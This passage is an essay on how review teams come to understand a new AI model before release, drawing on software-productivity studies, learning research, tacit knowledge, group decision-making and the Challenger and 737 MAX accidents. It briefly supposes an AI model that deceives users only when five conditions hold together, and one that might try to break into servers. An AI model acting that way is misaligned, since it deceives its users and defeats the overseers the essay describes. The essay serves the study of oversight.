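Gut and Goldman did find two other distortions. Sornette's group seems to have averaged only the periods in which the relation between team size and output was statistically significant, which excludes many periods in which extra people made little difference. When Gut and Goldman put these periods back, the number of Scholtes's projects with rising output per person dropped from 55 to 42. Scholtes's method is distorted by the first months of a project, when a founder may upload code written long before, which looks like an enormous burst of work by a team of one or two. Leaving out the first 330 days raised the number of Scholtes's projects with rising output per person from none to 11. After both corrections, output per person rises in about 85% of all the projects by Sornette's method and about 37% by Scholtes's, so the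 gap is still large.

### Newer studies

In *Big Data = Big Insights?*, Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022) used a better sample to try to settle whether larger teams produce less per person. Most projects on GitHub are tiny, so they drew 201 projects from ten bands of team size, ranging from 2 members to 1,711. They measured output over 42-week periods in eight ways, including commits, lines of code and the complexity of the changes. Output per person fell as teams grew by every measure. Among teams with similar patterns of collaboration, it fell by 22% to 30% each time the team size doubled.

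A decline of this size does not make a project later, because twice as many people each producing 30% less still produce 40% more in total. Total output in these projects grows roughly as team size raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.6, close to the 0.5 used earlier to illustrate the economists' curve for duplicated research. Team size alone explains at most 11% of the variation in output per person.

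Gote and colleagues also found that output per person is much lower in teams whose members more often edit code that somebody else wrote. They cite an earlier study by three of them, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (Gote, Scholtes and Schweitzer, 2019), in which developers were less productive when editing other people's code than when editing their own. A likely reason is that they first have to understand what the other person wrote, although people may also leave the hardest code to others.

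*Oops!...I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated part of the 2022 study on ten projects, using four different programs to extract the data. Output per person fell with team size whichever program was used, but how steeply it fell depended on the measure of output. The estimates imply that doubling a team raises the total number of commits by about 40%, but the total change in the number of functions (the named blocks that make up a program) by only 4% to 7%. The total falls slightly when output is measured with a formula that estimates the mental effort behind a change. The 2022 data for the same ten projects show a gentler decline on most measures, so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

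Other studies that Gut and Goldman review had mixed results. Murić and colleagues found that, in projects with fewer than 20 contributors, output per person rose with team size, though more slowly beyond ten members. Teams did best when a few developers did most of the work and others helped occasionally, an arrangement similar to Brooks's surgical team. Lavazza and colleagues studied industrial projects and in most cases could not establish whether larger projects were more or less efficient.

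None of these studies observed how adding people to a late project changes its finishing date. They measure how much code people produce in a given period, which is closer to throughput than to elapsed time, and volunteers come and go as they like. QSM, which sells tools for estimating software projects, examined schedules in its own database. Large teams did not take notably longer than average. On small projects they delivered in average time or less for the industry, but this advantage disappeared at about 100,000 lines of code. The clearer effects on large projects were higher costs and lower quality. The data give good reason to expect less from each additional person, at least in large teams, but little reason to think that adding people usually causes delay.

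### From writing a system to reviewing one

Ramp-up applies to reviewers as much as to programmers, and it matters most when the time for review is short. Amodei describes waiting periods of 14 to 90 days. Suppose the company in the example above adds its two newcomers on the first day of the wait. In 14 days, the enlarged team does six person-weeks of review instead of the eight the original four would have done. In 90 days, or about 13 weeks, the enlarged team does 66 person-weeks instead of 52.

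Reviewers of an AI model probably lose less work than programmers when a task is divided again. When two programmers split a half-written program, they may have to rewrite much of it so that the halves fit together. A reviewer who has finished counting how many dangerous requests a model refuses can hand the remaining tests to a newcomer, and the count remains valid. More is lost when a newcomer takes over an unfinished investigation, because they have to work out which explanations the first reviewer rejected, and why, or test them again.

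Communication takes up reviewers' time only to the extent that their findings depend on one another. If fifty people run separate tests and 49 of them report to the fiftieth, they need 49 conversations, instead of the 1,225 needed for every pair to talk. Programmers can also design a system so that they have less to discuss. Brooks gave every OS/360 programmer a workbook that grew to over 10,000 pages, but by 1995 he agreed with the computer scientist David Parnas that programmers work best when they don't see the inside of one another's parts of the system. Reviewers cannot redesign a finished model in this way.

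A developer can avoid some of these delays by assembling its reviewers before the review begins. It decides when to train a model, so it has time to recruit people, teach them the tools and let them practise on the previous model. Nobody has to interrupt the review to train a newcomer, and the team divides the work only once. Brooks's law is therefore a better reason to hire reviewers early than to hire fewer of them. However early they are hired, though, they cannot study what is new in the next model until it exists.

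## How long do people take to understand something new, and do more people shorten it?

Once the new model exists, its reviewers have to learn what it does and why, and each can learn only so fast. Reading speed is the easiest limit to measure. *How many words do we read per minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most people between 175 and 300. *A Lingering Question Addressed* compared reading with listening directly and confirmed that people read about as fast as they can comfortably follow speech. The limit therefore probably lies in how fast people process language, and a better page layout would not remove it.

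The Psychologist pointed out that Brysbaert's paper, which has more than 19,000 words, takes about 80 minutes to read. At that speed, a 300-page report with 400 words on each page would take less than nine hours. The careful reader in the earlier example, who needed thirty hours for a long report, must have spent most of them on something other than reading, such as comparing a table with a claim forty pages earlier. Ronald Carver estimated in older work that people memorise a text at 138 words a minute. Brysbaert doubts that readers have such distinct speeds, but even at that pace the 300 pages would take only half of the thirty hours.

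Working memory, which is what a person can keep in mind and use at one moment, puts a tighter limit on thinking. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller estimated that it holds about seven chunks, where a chunk is anything the person treats as a single item, such as a familiar word instead of its separate letters. *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (Cowan, 2001) reviewed the later evidence and lowered the estimate to between three and five.

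Halford and colleagues (2005), in *How many variables can humans process?*, tested how many variables people can handle at once in problems that they cannot easily split up. For example, fertiliser might help wheat only in wet years, and then only on sandy soil. Someone who looks at the rainfall alone, or the soil alone, misses the pattern. Participants interpreted graphs of such patterns. They became slower and less accurate when the number of variables rose from three to four, and with five they did no better than chance. The participants were 30 academics, according to the University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), so lack of education does not explain the results.

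If an AI model deceived its users only when five conditions held together, five reviewers who each studied one condition would not find the pattern. They could find it by having a computer try all the combinations, but only if they knew which five conditions to vary. People can also get around the limit by merging several things into one chunk, though they have to learn the chunk first. Once a doctor has learned to recognise shock, for example, they no longer have to relate a fast pulse, low blood pressure and cold skin to one another, which leaves more capacity to think about the cause.

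### Ideas that depend on other ideas

A child who doesn't understand multiplication cannot understand square roots. Much of what people learn depends in this way on something they learned before, and extra people help less with learning of this kind than with other sequential work. One painter can apply the second coat after another has finished the first, but one person's understanding of multiplication brings nobody else closer to understanding square roots.

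Suppose that understanding a system takes twenty ideas, that each takes a week to work out, and that eight of them form a chain in which each depends on the one before. One person working alone needs twenty weeks. Colleagues can work out the other twelve ideas while one person works through the chain, but that person still has to learn those twelve to understand the whole system. If learning each one from a colleague takes a working day, the person needs about ten and a half weeks in total. If learning an idea takes as long as working it out, the colleagues save no time.

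Learning something is usually much quicker than discovering it. Mathematicians took about a century and a half after Newton and Leibniz to make calculus rigorous, and students now learn the result in a term or two. They skip the failed attempts, and they have better notation, worked examples and a teacher who can see where they went wrong.

Whether a company could save time by hiring unusually fast learners depends partly on how much learning rates differ. In *An astonishing regularity in student learning rate*, Koedinger, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) examined 1.3 million interactions between students and educational software. They found that, in the right conditions, people improve at remarkably similar rates each time they practise, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *The myth of the fast learner*. Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali found the same in another large sample, in *Replicating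 an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*. Skycak, in *Critique of Paper*, objects that the rates differ more than this language suggests, and that the method ignores what students learn from the lesson before practising. Someone who grasps most of the idea from the lesson and needs only a few exercises afterwards can appear to learn no faster than anybody else.

These students were practising skills that somebody already knew how to teach, so the results provide little evidence about who would be quickest to explain a system that nobody understands. They do give a company some reason to choose reviewers who already know about similar models, since a reviewer who starts with fifteen of the twenty ideas has only five left to learn.

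### What the programmers know

Learning from a colleague is quick only if the colleague can pass the idea on. Peter Naur argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that programmers can do this only in part. In his view, they mainly produce their own understanding of how the program deals with some activity in the world, and the code and documents are secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. People who have a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who comprehended an AI model would have a theory of it in this sense.

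Naur's main example is a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a particular computer. A second group of programmers wanted to adapt it to another computer and a slightly larger programming language. They had the annotated code, long written discussions of the design, and the original programmers' advice. In several of their main proposals, they still ignored features discussed at length in the documents and relied on patches that would have ruined the design. The original programmers saw this at once and suggested simple solutions that used what was already there. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the original programmers' help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it useless.

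Another example is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The programmers who installed it and diagnosed its faults had worked on it full-time for years, including while it was still being designed, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documents and full guidance, but regularly ran into problems that the first group solved easily.

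Naur thinks documents fall short because using a theory means seeing similarities that nobody can reduce to rules. A student may know that force equals mass times acceleration and still not see how the law applies to both a pendulum and a planet. Likewise, a programmer has to see whether a new request resembles something the program already does. Newcomers learn this by working closely with people who have the theory, as music students learn from a teacher. This is one reason ramp-up takes experienced people's time.

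Naur calls a program dead once its team has dispersed, even if it still runs. He says it is "strictly impossible" to recover the theory from documents alone, and advises a new team to throw the code away and solve the problem again. Two examples cannot support so strong a claim, especially since the second group did get the compiler it wanted. Naur also makes the weaker claim that revival is costly and likely to produce a different theory. Barn and Clark object that a program may have several theories, and that people must be able to state them independently of the program. If people can do that, good documents could convey more of the theory than Naur allows.

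Naur's argument also only partly supports the view that understanding takes a fixed series of steps. He writes that a theory has no inherent division into parts, which makes it hard to divide among specialists. But he says it has no inherent order either, so two people may build the same theory in different orders. On this account, understanding takes a long time mainly because one person has to build the whole theory.

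The second group could turn to the compiler's original programmers, but the developers who trained an AI model never had a full theory of how it works, so its reviewers have to build one. If the company then disbands the review team, it will still have the team's reports, but the next team may misread them, as the second group misread the compiler's documents. Keeping some of the same people from one model to the next would preserve some of the team's understanding.

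### A laser that nobody could build from the instructions

In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins found a similar problem among physicists. The TEA laser is a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure, which makes it more powerful than earlier ones. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in 1970. In the summer of 1971, Collins held long interviews with members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He later visited the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

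Several of the people Collins spoke to had tried to build the laser from written sources alone, but none had succeeded, even with access to unpublished reports. Those who did build one had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser. Two people said they had tried and failed to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built one. Anyone who had built the simpler version could build another in a few days.

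Collins later told Physics Today's *Q&A* about one detail that the articles left out. People working from a circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench. This made the wire to the top electrode too long, and its inductance (its opposition to sudden changes in current) stopped the laser from working. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode.

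Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use without putting it into words. Collins thinks all knowledge depends on it, including mathematics. A teacher can spend a week teaching a class to solve equations by moving the x's to one side, but only because the pupils already know how to use symbols. They know, for instance, that an x in chalk means the same as an x in ink, and nobody could list everything of this kind that they know.

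People with tacit knowledge may not know which parts of it matter. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the laser electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be cut very precisely. A laboratory that tried could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that the British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 by cooperating on this.

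Besides tacit knowledge, competition between the university laboratories was an obstacle. Some scientists answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, and one said that people publish enough to show they have done something but never enough to let others do it. Fuller instructions might therefore have helped. A later article was unusually detailed, with scale drawings and part numbers, but one American laboratory that used it began by telephoning its authors, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from a different material. Collins also acknowledges that he chose a case that suited his argument, because the technique was new and much of the knowledge lay in physical equipment.

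Outside auditors of an AI company could face both obstacles, because the company's reports may omit things it wants to keep from competitors and things its staff do not realise an outsider needs to know. Reading the reports more carefully would not solve either problem. Auditors would have a better chance of learning what is missing if they worked alongside the company's own reviewers on the same model.

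### The burden of knowledge

A physicist who already knew about lasers could learn to build this one in a few visits, but becoming a physicist takes years. Benjamin Jones (2008), a different economist from the Jones whose growth models appeared earlier, writes in *The Burden of Knowledge and the “Death of the Renaissance Man”* that to stand on the shoulders of giants, as Newton put it, "one must first climb up their backs". As knowledge accumulates, each generation has more to learn, and inventors can respond by studying for longer or by learning about a narrower field.

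Jones looked for both responses in about 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the birth dates of more than 55,000 inventors. Among inventors who got their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at that patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. The chance that a lone inventor switched fields from one patent to the next fell by about 6% per decade, which suggests that expertise was narrowing. The average number of inventors per patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33.

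The differences between fields tell us more about dividing work. Patents that built on a larger body of earlier patents had bigger teams, and the lone inventors behind such patents were less likely to switch fields. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average, while patents for amusement devices had 1.41. But in 31 of 36 fields, the average age at first patent was about 29. Inventors in fields with more to know did not start noticeably later, but apparently learned a smaller part of their field and worked with more colleagues.

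Jones's example of the microprocessor supports the view that specialists can share work that none of them could do alone. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor. Neither knew how to turn it into a working chip, but Federico Faggin did. None of the three needed to know everything the others knew, partly because they could test whether the finished chip worked. Reviewers who divide the study of an AI model have no equally clear test of whether their combined judgement is right.

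In Jones's mathematical model, specialisation also makes each inventor less productive, so an economy needs more and more inventors to keep growing at the same rate. He offers this as a reason why productivity did not grow faster during the twentieth century even though the number of researchers rose enormously.

The evidence on age is weaker than the rest, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he looked up, and those were not a random sample. The trends may also have other causes. *Against the burden of knowledge*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, blames the decay of academic institutions, arguing that cautious funders and a closed circle of reviewers favour older researchers and safe, labour-intensive projects. One reader suggested that researchers may be older simply because the population is. Decay in universities could explain some of the trends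 in academic papers, but it does not explain the growth of patent teams well, because Jones found that growth in every field of technology and among every type of patent owner, including companies.

The essay's better argument is that knowledge does not have to accumulate. Medieval astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the positions of the planets with an elaborate system of circles upon circles, which could take a lifetime to learn. After Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, later astronomers no longer needed most of that system. The essay also points out that people can use a tool without learning how it works, as a biologist can use an electron microscope without knowing how to build one.

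Jones accepts that a scientific revolution or better teaching could lighten the burden, though he suspects that human biology limits how fast anyone can learn. But a simpler theory can take a long time to find. Copernicus published his in 1543, and Kepler did not publish the elliptical orbits that made it accurate until 1609. Today a student can learn both in a few lessons. As another reader of the essay objected, the people who develop a new theory usually have to master the old one as well, if only to show why theirs is better, so the time saved goes only to those who learn it later.

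### Do large fields change their minds more slowly?

If thousands of people study the same subject, one of them should be more likely to find the simpler theory, but the others also have to notice it. *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021) examined 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. It used the most-cited papers as a measure of a field's central ideas, and compared years when a field published few papers with years when it published many.

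In larger fields, the most-cited papers changed less from year to year. Chu and Evans ranked the 50 most-cited papers in each field and calculated the correlation between each year's ranking and the next, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. They estimate a correlation of 0.25 for a field that publishes 1,000 papers a year and 0.74 for one that publishes 100,000. In electrical engineering, the most-cited 1% of papers received 8.6% of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7% when it published 100,000. They also measured disruption, which is high when later papers cite a new paper without citing the older work it built on. About 49% of papers were disruptive in fields with 1,000 papers a year, compared with 13% in fields with 100,000.

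Chu and Evans suggest two reasons. Readers with too much to read may judge each new paper by how it relates to papers they already know, and so give unfamiliar ideas little attention. New ideas may also arrive so quickly that none has time to spread before others compete with it. They compare this to dropping sand on a pile, where a single grain can set off an avalanche across the whole pile if the sand falls slowly, but many small slides interfere with one another if it falls fast.

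Large fields may instead change slowly because they are old. A young field may try many approaches until it finds one that works, which then attracts more researchers and stays central because it works. In their *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, Chu and Evans say they cannot rule this out directly. They try to separate size from age by controlling for the calendar year and for lasting differences between subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in papers raises the correlation by 0.09, about as much as 15 more years of age. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, far less than the difference between 0.25 and 0.74. Size still seems to matter, but much of the difference between small and large fields probably has other causes.

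The researchers also followed individual authors. In electrical engineering, when the field published ten times as many papers, the same author's citations were about two percentage points more likely to go to the top 1% of most-cited papers. This counts against the idea that the pattern comes only from newer researchers with different habits. It does not show that people understood less, since authors may cite a famous paper just to show a reviewer where their work belongs. The study also did not measure how long explanations took.

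A team of people reviewing AI is much smaller than a scientific field, but in the earlier team of 100, each member had 99 colleagues' findings to read. If each colleague writes 1,000 words a day, reading them all takes almost seven hours each day at Brysbaert's average speed. Reviewers would have to skip most of the findings, and might skip the unfamiliar one that matters. A team of ten would need less than 40 minutes to read everything. A larger team could appoint people to select what everybody should read, but those people would have to recognise an important finding before anybody had explained why it mattered.

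### Finding an explanation and passing it on

It takes time for somebody to find a good explanation of a discovery, and more time for everyone who needs that explanation to learn it. Adding people can shorten both periods, but in different ways.

More people can look for an explanation in more places at once. Suppose an explanation requires five insights in order, each step has twenty plausible ideas, only one of them right, and testing an idea takes a week. One person would need an average of about ten and a half weeks per step, or about a year in total. Twenty people could test all the ideas for each step at once and finish in five weeks. A twenty-first person wouldn't speed this up unless the right idea was missing from the list. In that case, a newcomer who thought of it might contribute more than the other twenty.

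A British and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building the more advanced version of the TEA laser, so without the Canadians it might have arrived only slightly later. Neither laboratory had thought of the simpler version, although Collins calls the idea very simple in retrospect. The Canadians who built it had ignored written and spoken assurances that it could not work. One group that thinks differently may therefore save much more time than several that think alike.

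Once an explanation exists, many people can learn it at the same time. If everyone who understands it can teach one other person in a week, one expert becomes two after a week and 128 after seven. A lecture or a good textbook can reach many people sooner. A blog post on Chu and Evans's study, *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (PNAS, 2021), observes that new tools can also spread quickly in large fields if a small laboratory can check for itself that they work. Its examples are CRISPR, a gene-editing method, and deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.

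At the start, however, the only people who can teach are those who made the discovery. One of the TEA laser's inventors told Collins that requests for lectures and conference appearances had stopped his development programme for a year. The British laboratory that helped most of the others became harder to reach as it received more enquiries. The same could happen to the few reviewers who first work out why an AI model behaves as it does. The company would want them to brief its executives, regulators and auditors, and to start on the next model. Training other people to give the briefings would free some of the reviewers' time.

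The number of people who have to learn the explanation depends on who decides whether to release the model. If the reviewers who found the explanation also make that decision, passing it on takes hardly any time. If regulators and auditors must understand it as well, they need time to learn it, much as mathematicians have to digest a proof after somebody has found it. Suppose that finding the explanation takes four months and passing it on takes two. Twice as many good teachers might cut the review from six months to five, but to get it below four the company would have to find the explanation sooner.

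## Does anyone have to understand the whole system?

So far we have mostly assumed that the people who decide whether to release a model must learn how it works. But people often rely on results that nobody involved could explain in full. If a company could oversee an AI model this way, each specialist could study one part, and nobody would have to spend months learning how the parts fit together. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can understand something that none of its members understands. For oversight, the important question is whether such a group would notice a danger that arises only when several parts act together.

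### A paper with 99 authors

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, describes a physics experiment on charmed particles, which decay almost as soon as they form. Preparing the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took about 50 more. Five groups in different places searched more than two million pictures and found 47 events of the right kind. One of these groups spent 60 person-years on about a third of the data. A single physicist would have needed at least four working lifetimes to do all this, and the result would have been out of date long before they finished. William Bugg, one of the physics paper's 99 authors, expected somebody to find a considerably better technique within three years.

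Many of the authors would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. All the authors were experimentalists, so none could have revised the theory if the result had required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Still, it would be odd to say that nobody knows the result, and Hardwig offers two alternatives. A person may be able to know something "vicariously", by knowing that somebody else has the evidence. Or the community of physicists may know the result, although no single physicist does. Hardwig lets the reader choose, but insists that relying on experts is rational, because people who tried to work out everything for themselves would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

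Likewise, an executive could accept the testers' finding that a model refuses 98% of dangerous requests, without knowing how they counted. But Hardwig allows people to reject an expert's word if the expert has an interest in the outcome. This exception matters for AI because many of the people who know a model best work for the company that wants to sell it.

The physicists had also set out to measure particular quantities, so they could decide in advance what each group would contribute. Overseers often can't do this, because people who ask whether a model is dangerous in some unforeseen way don't know which findings they will have to combine. Even the physicists did some work to bring the parts together. The few who understood most about the data drafted the paper, and then the team met to argue about the methods of analysis.

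### Can a group understand what no member does?

A person can know that it is raining without knowing why. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a piece of knowledge can apparently stand alone in this way, while what people understand seems more structured and interconnected. A group might therefore know many facts about a system without understanding it.

*Group Understanding* (Boyd, 2019) sets out three requirements for understanding. To understand why a glass broke, a person needs a picture of what happened, the picture has to be right, and the person has to grasp how the facts explain the break. Members of a group can easily hold different facts, but it is harder to explain how the group could grasp a connection that no member grasps.

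We can't tell whether a group understands something by counting the members who do. Boyd imagines two historians, one who thinks Rome fell because of invasions and one who thinks it fell because of corruption. Either cause would have been enough, so each historian partly understands what happened. But together they can't give a consistent explanation, because each rejects the other's.

Voting on the separate facts can also go wrong, as Boyd shows by adapting a paradox from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Suppose a model is dangerous only if it can break into a company's servers and would try to. One reviewer thinks it can but wouldn't try, another thinks it would try but can't, and a third thinks it can and would. If they vote on each question separately, majorities say that it can and that it would, so the group should call it dangerous. If they vote directly on whether it is dangerous, two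 out of three say no.

Boyd nevertheless thinks that groups can understand things their members do not, partly because groups do things that seem to require such understanding. The anthropologist Edwin Hutchins described a US Navy crew that safely anchored its ship after a serious malfunction, which nobody on the bridge could have done alone. Boyd compares this to several friends pulling a man out of a river with a rope that none of them could hold alone. Similarly, in his view, a group grasps an explanation if its members have the relevant information between them and rely on one another to reach a goal that they know they cannot reach separately.

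Boyd illustrates this with two garages that employ equally skilled specialists. In one, the mechanics trust one another and pass each car along in a fixed order. In the other, they distrust one another, talk little and keep rechecking each other's work. A car comes in with an odd noise caused jointly by faults in its brakes and wheel alignment. Either garage would get rid of the noise, but according to Boyd only the first would understand it, because its mechanics would talk to one another and discover the cause.

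Critics reply that such groups produce understanding but do not possess it. Uygun Tunç (2023), in *The subject of knowledge in collaborative science*, makes the same distinction about knowledge and argues that individuals can know what a collaboration has produced. *Do Scientific Communities Understand* proposes a "fictionalist" account of communal understanding instead of a literal one. Boyd answers that no mechanic understands how to fix the whole car, so if that understanding exists, it must belong to the group. Delarivière (2020), in *Collective Understanding*, also defends group understanding, arguing that we attribute understanding mainly because of what somebody can do.

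The noise example does not settle the matter in Boyd's favour, because once the brake and alignment specialists have talked, presumably at least one of them sees how the two faults combine. That person understands the noise, even if they know nothing about engines. If neither sees it, the garage might still stop the noise by repairing both faults, but it could not tell the owner what had caused the noise.

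The mechanics also had a noise to investigate, while overseers have to find dangers that have not yet caused any trouble. A well-organised group can answer many questions by sending them to the right members, but somebody has to think of the questions first. The trust that makes the first garage efficient could become a weakness if each mechanic assumes a colleague has checked the place where their jobs meet.

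Overseers may not need anyone who understands the whole system. For each danger, they need at least one person who understands all the parts involved well enough to see how they combine, but nobody knows in advance which parts those will be.

### Facts that a group has but does not use

Psychologists have tested how well groups combine what their members know. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. They wrote 16 facts about each candidate. Candidate A had eight good points and four bad ones, B and C had four of each, and the other facts were neutral.

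In some groups, every student read all 48 facts. In others, each student read only 30, which Stasser and Titus had chosen to make A look worse than he was. In one version, each student saw all four of A's bad points but only two of his good ones, and all four of B's good points but only one of his bad ones. The four students in a group still had every fact between them, and Stasser and Titus warned them in the instructions that the others might know things they did not.

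Of the 18 groups with full information, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with divided information. A random choice would have been right a third of the time. In the version that favoured B, discussion made things worse by raising the share of students who preferred B from 61% to 75%. Psychologists now call this a hidden profile, a problem in which the group can find the best answer only by combining what its members know separately.

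*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 such studies, by Lu, Yuan and McLeod. It found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when members had different information than when everybody had all of it. The article also notes that larger groups tend to talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on what everybody already knows, but do not necessarily bring up more of the facts that only one person has.

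Stasser and Titus's explanation makes this unsurprising. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact that only one member knows then has a 30% chance of coming up, while a fact that everyone knows has a 76% chance in a group of four and a 94% chance in a group of eight. Adding people therefore makes the group more likely to discuss facts that everyone knows, but no more likely to hear a fact that only one person knows.

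More thorough discussion is not enough to solve the problem. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt had individuals read the record of a discussion in which a group had exchanged all its information. Readers whose own information had pointed to a wrong answer still hardly ever found the best one, because they judged the new facts in light of their existing preference. Paying people did not help much either. When Lightle, Kagel and Arkes (2008) gave each fact a numerical rating and offered money for the right choice, groups again did worse than guessing.

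Some groups do better. In *Group decision making in hidden profile situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues found that, among 135 groups of three, those whose members disagreed at the start solved the problem more often than those that agreed on a wrong answer. Stasser and Titus had expected disagreement to help in their earlier experiment, but it did not. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups clues to a crime. Strangers did best if everybody had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did best if the clues were divided. A company could use both findings by keeping a review team together and asking its members to write down their own conclusions before they meet.

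These experiments probably exaggerate the problem for professional reviewers, who know one another's specialities and write reports. The students had no such arrangements, and nobody was responsible for collecting the facts. The experiments also suggest that such a person could help. Among the students who read all 48 facts, 67% preferred A before any discussion, so one fully informed student was far more likely to be right than four students with divided information.

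Anybody can read 48 facts in a few minutes, but reading everything that reviewers write about an AI model may take weeks. The students also only had to add up good and bad points, whereas findings about an AI model, like the surgeon's reports, may be alarming together even if each one is reassuring.

### The *Challenger* decision

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets because the joint's rubber seals did not work properly in the cold. The evening before, 34 engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had discussed the forecast by telephone from three places. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching, but they could not prove that cold had damaged the seals on earlier flights, and the company's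 managers overruled them.

Part of the trouble was that the engineers compared only the flights with damaged seals, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident added the flights without damage. Heat or gas had damaged seals on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F (19°C) or above, but on all four flights at 63°F (17°C) or below. The information about the undamaged flights already existed, but nobody had compared it with the rest.

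The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), uses the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from learning important things even when nobody hides them. NASA and its contractors divided the work by speciality, so most people could not judge the findings of other groups. Before each launch, senior managers received summaries that had become shorter at each level of review. On several flights, engineers had seen damage to the booster seals, investigated it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Managers further up mostly received that conclusion without the doubts and details behind it. Those who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not hear about the previous evening's argument over whether to launch.

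Writing more down might not have helped, because the managers already had more documents than they could read. A better-informed manager might have asked for the missing comparison. However, some engineers recognised the danger but lacked the evidence and authority to prevent the launch. An organisation therefore has to make sure that whoever sees how the facts fit together can act on it.

### The 737 MAX

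Two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, as the German broadcaster DW reported. In both cases, a function called MCAS pushed the nose down because a single sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft was about to stall.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked experts from NASA and nine foreign authorities to join its own experts in examining how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing did not evaluate MCAS as a complete function in the documents it submitted. Many of these were revisions of documents about the previous 737, and Boeing had split its description of MCAS among several documents.

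Boeing first designed the MCAS function for certain turns at high speed, then extended it to low speeds during flight tests. Boeing did not update the safety assessment because it considered high speed the critical case. Some documents for the FAA did not mention the extension. Somebody also decided to remove MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that assessed pilot training was not fully aware of it.

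Boeing expected pilots to correct the aircraft's trim if MCAS activated by mistake. But a faulty sensor that triggered MCAS would also affect other cockpit displays and warnings, which might distract the pilots from the trim. The reviewers found that Boeing had not adequately considered this combination. Specialists could easily examine the sensor, the software, the cockpit and the pilots separately, but somebody had to think about them together to see the danger.

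This case also gives some support to hiring more overseers. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the organisation that handled approvals for the FAA. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, with two technical staff for each Boeing programme. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought this might be too few, and that closer FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. With more engineers, the FAA could have kept more of the work in-house. But if each engineer had read only one of the scattered documents, they might still have overlooked the same things as the people at Boeing.

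### Why large projects usually work

These accidents are exceptions. The same review reports that airliners had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide over five years, and that only one passenger had died in an accident on a US airline in more than ten years. Airliners are this safe even though nobody understands every detail of one, so people can make very complex things safe without anyone understanding all of them.

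One reason is that engineers have had decades to learn which parts affect one another, often from earlier accidents. Another is that they design an aircraft so that specialists can work on its parts separately, while systems engineers keep track of how the parts fit together. A company that reviews an AI model could appoint people to do the same. But it would have much less experience, and the model's developers did not design its insides as separate parts.

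Whoever is responsible for integration also needs an up-to-date picture of the system. Boeing had analyzed how failures would affect the whole aircraft, but for the type of sensor that failed, it considered only the worst combination, in which the sensor on one side stopped working and the one on the other side gave false readings. Boeing already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it did not update the analysis when it introduced MCAS. It therefore overlooked how dangerous a single false reading had become.

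The reviewers recommended more experts, a fresh assessment of the whole aircraft whenever a change could affect safety, and a safety group that is independent of the designers and has the authority to influence the design. They wanted the work to be divided and somebody to combine the results. They did not conclude that the FAA should replace its specialists with people who understand everything.

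### What an integrator has to know

The person responsible for integration does not need to be able to do every specialist's job. Harry Collins, who studied the laser builders, and his colleague Robert Evans use the term "interactional expertise" for the ability to discuss a field as its members do, and follow their arguments, without being able to do the work. People acquire it by talking with specialists over a long time, and can also pick up some of the tacit knowledge that reports leave out.

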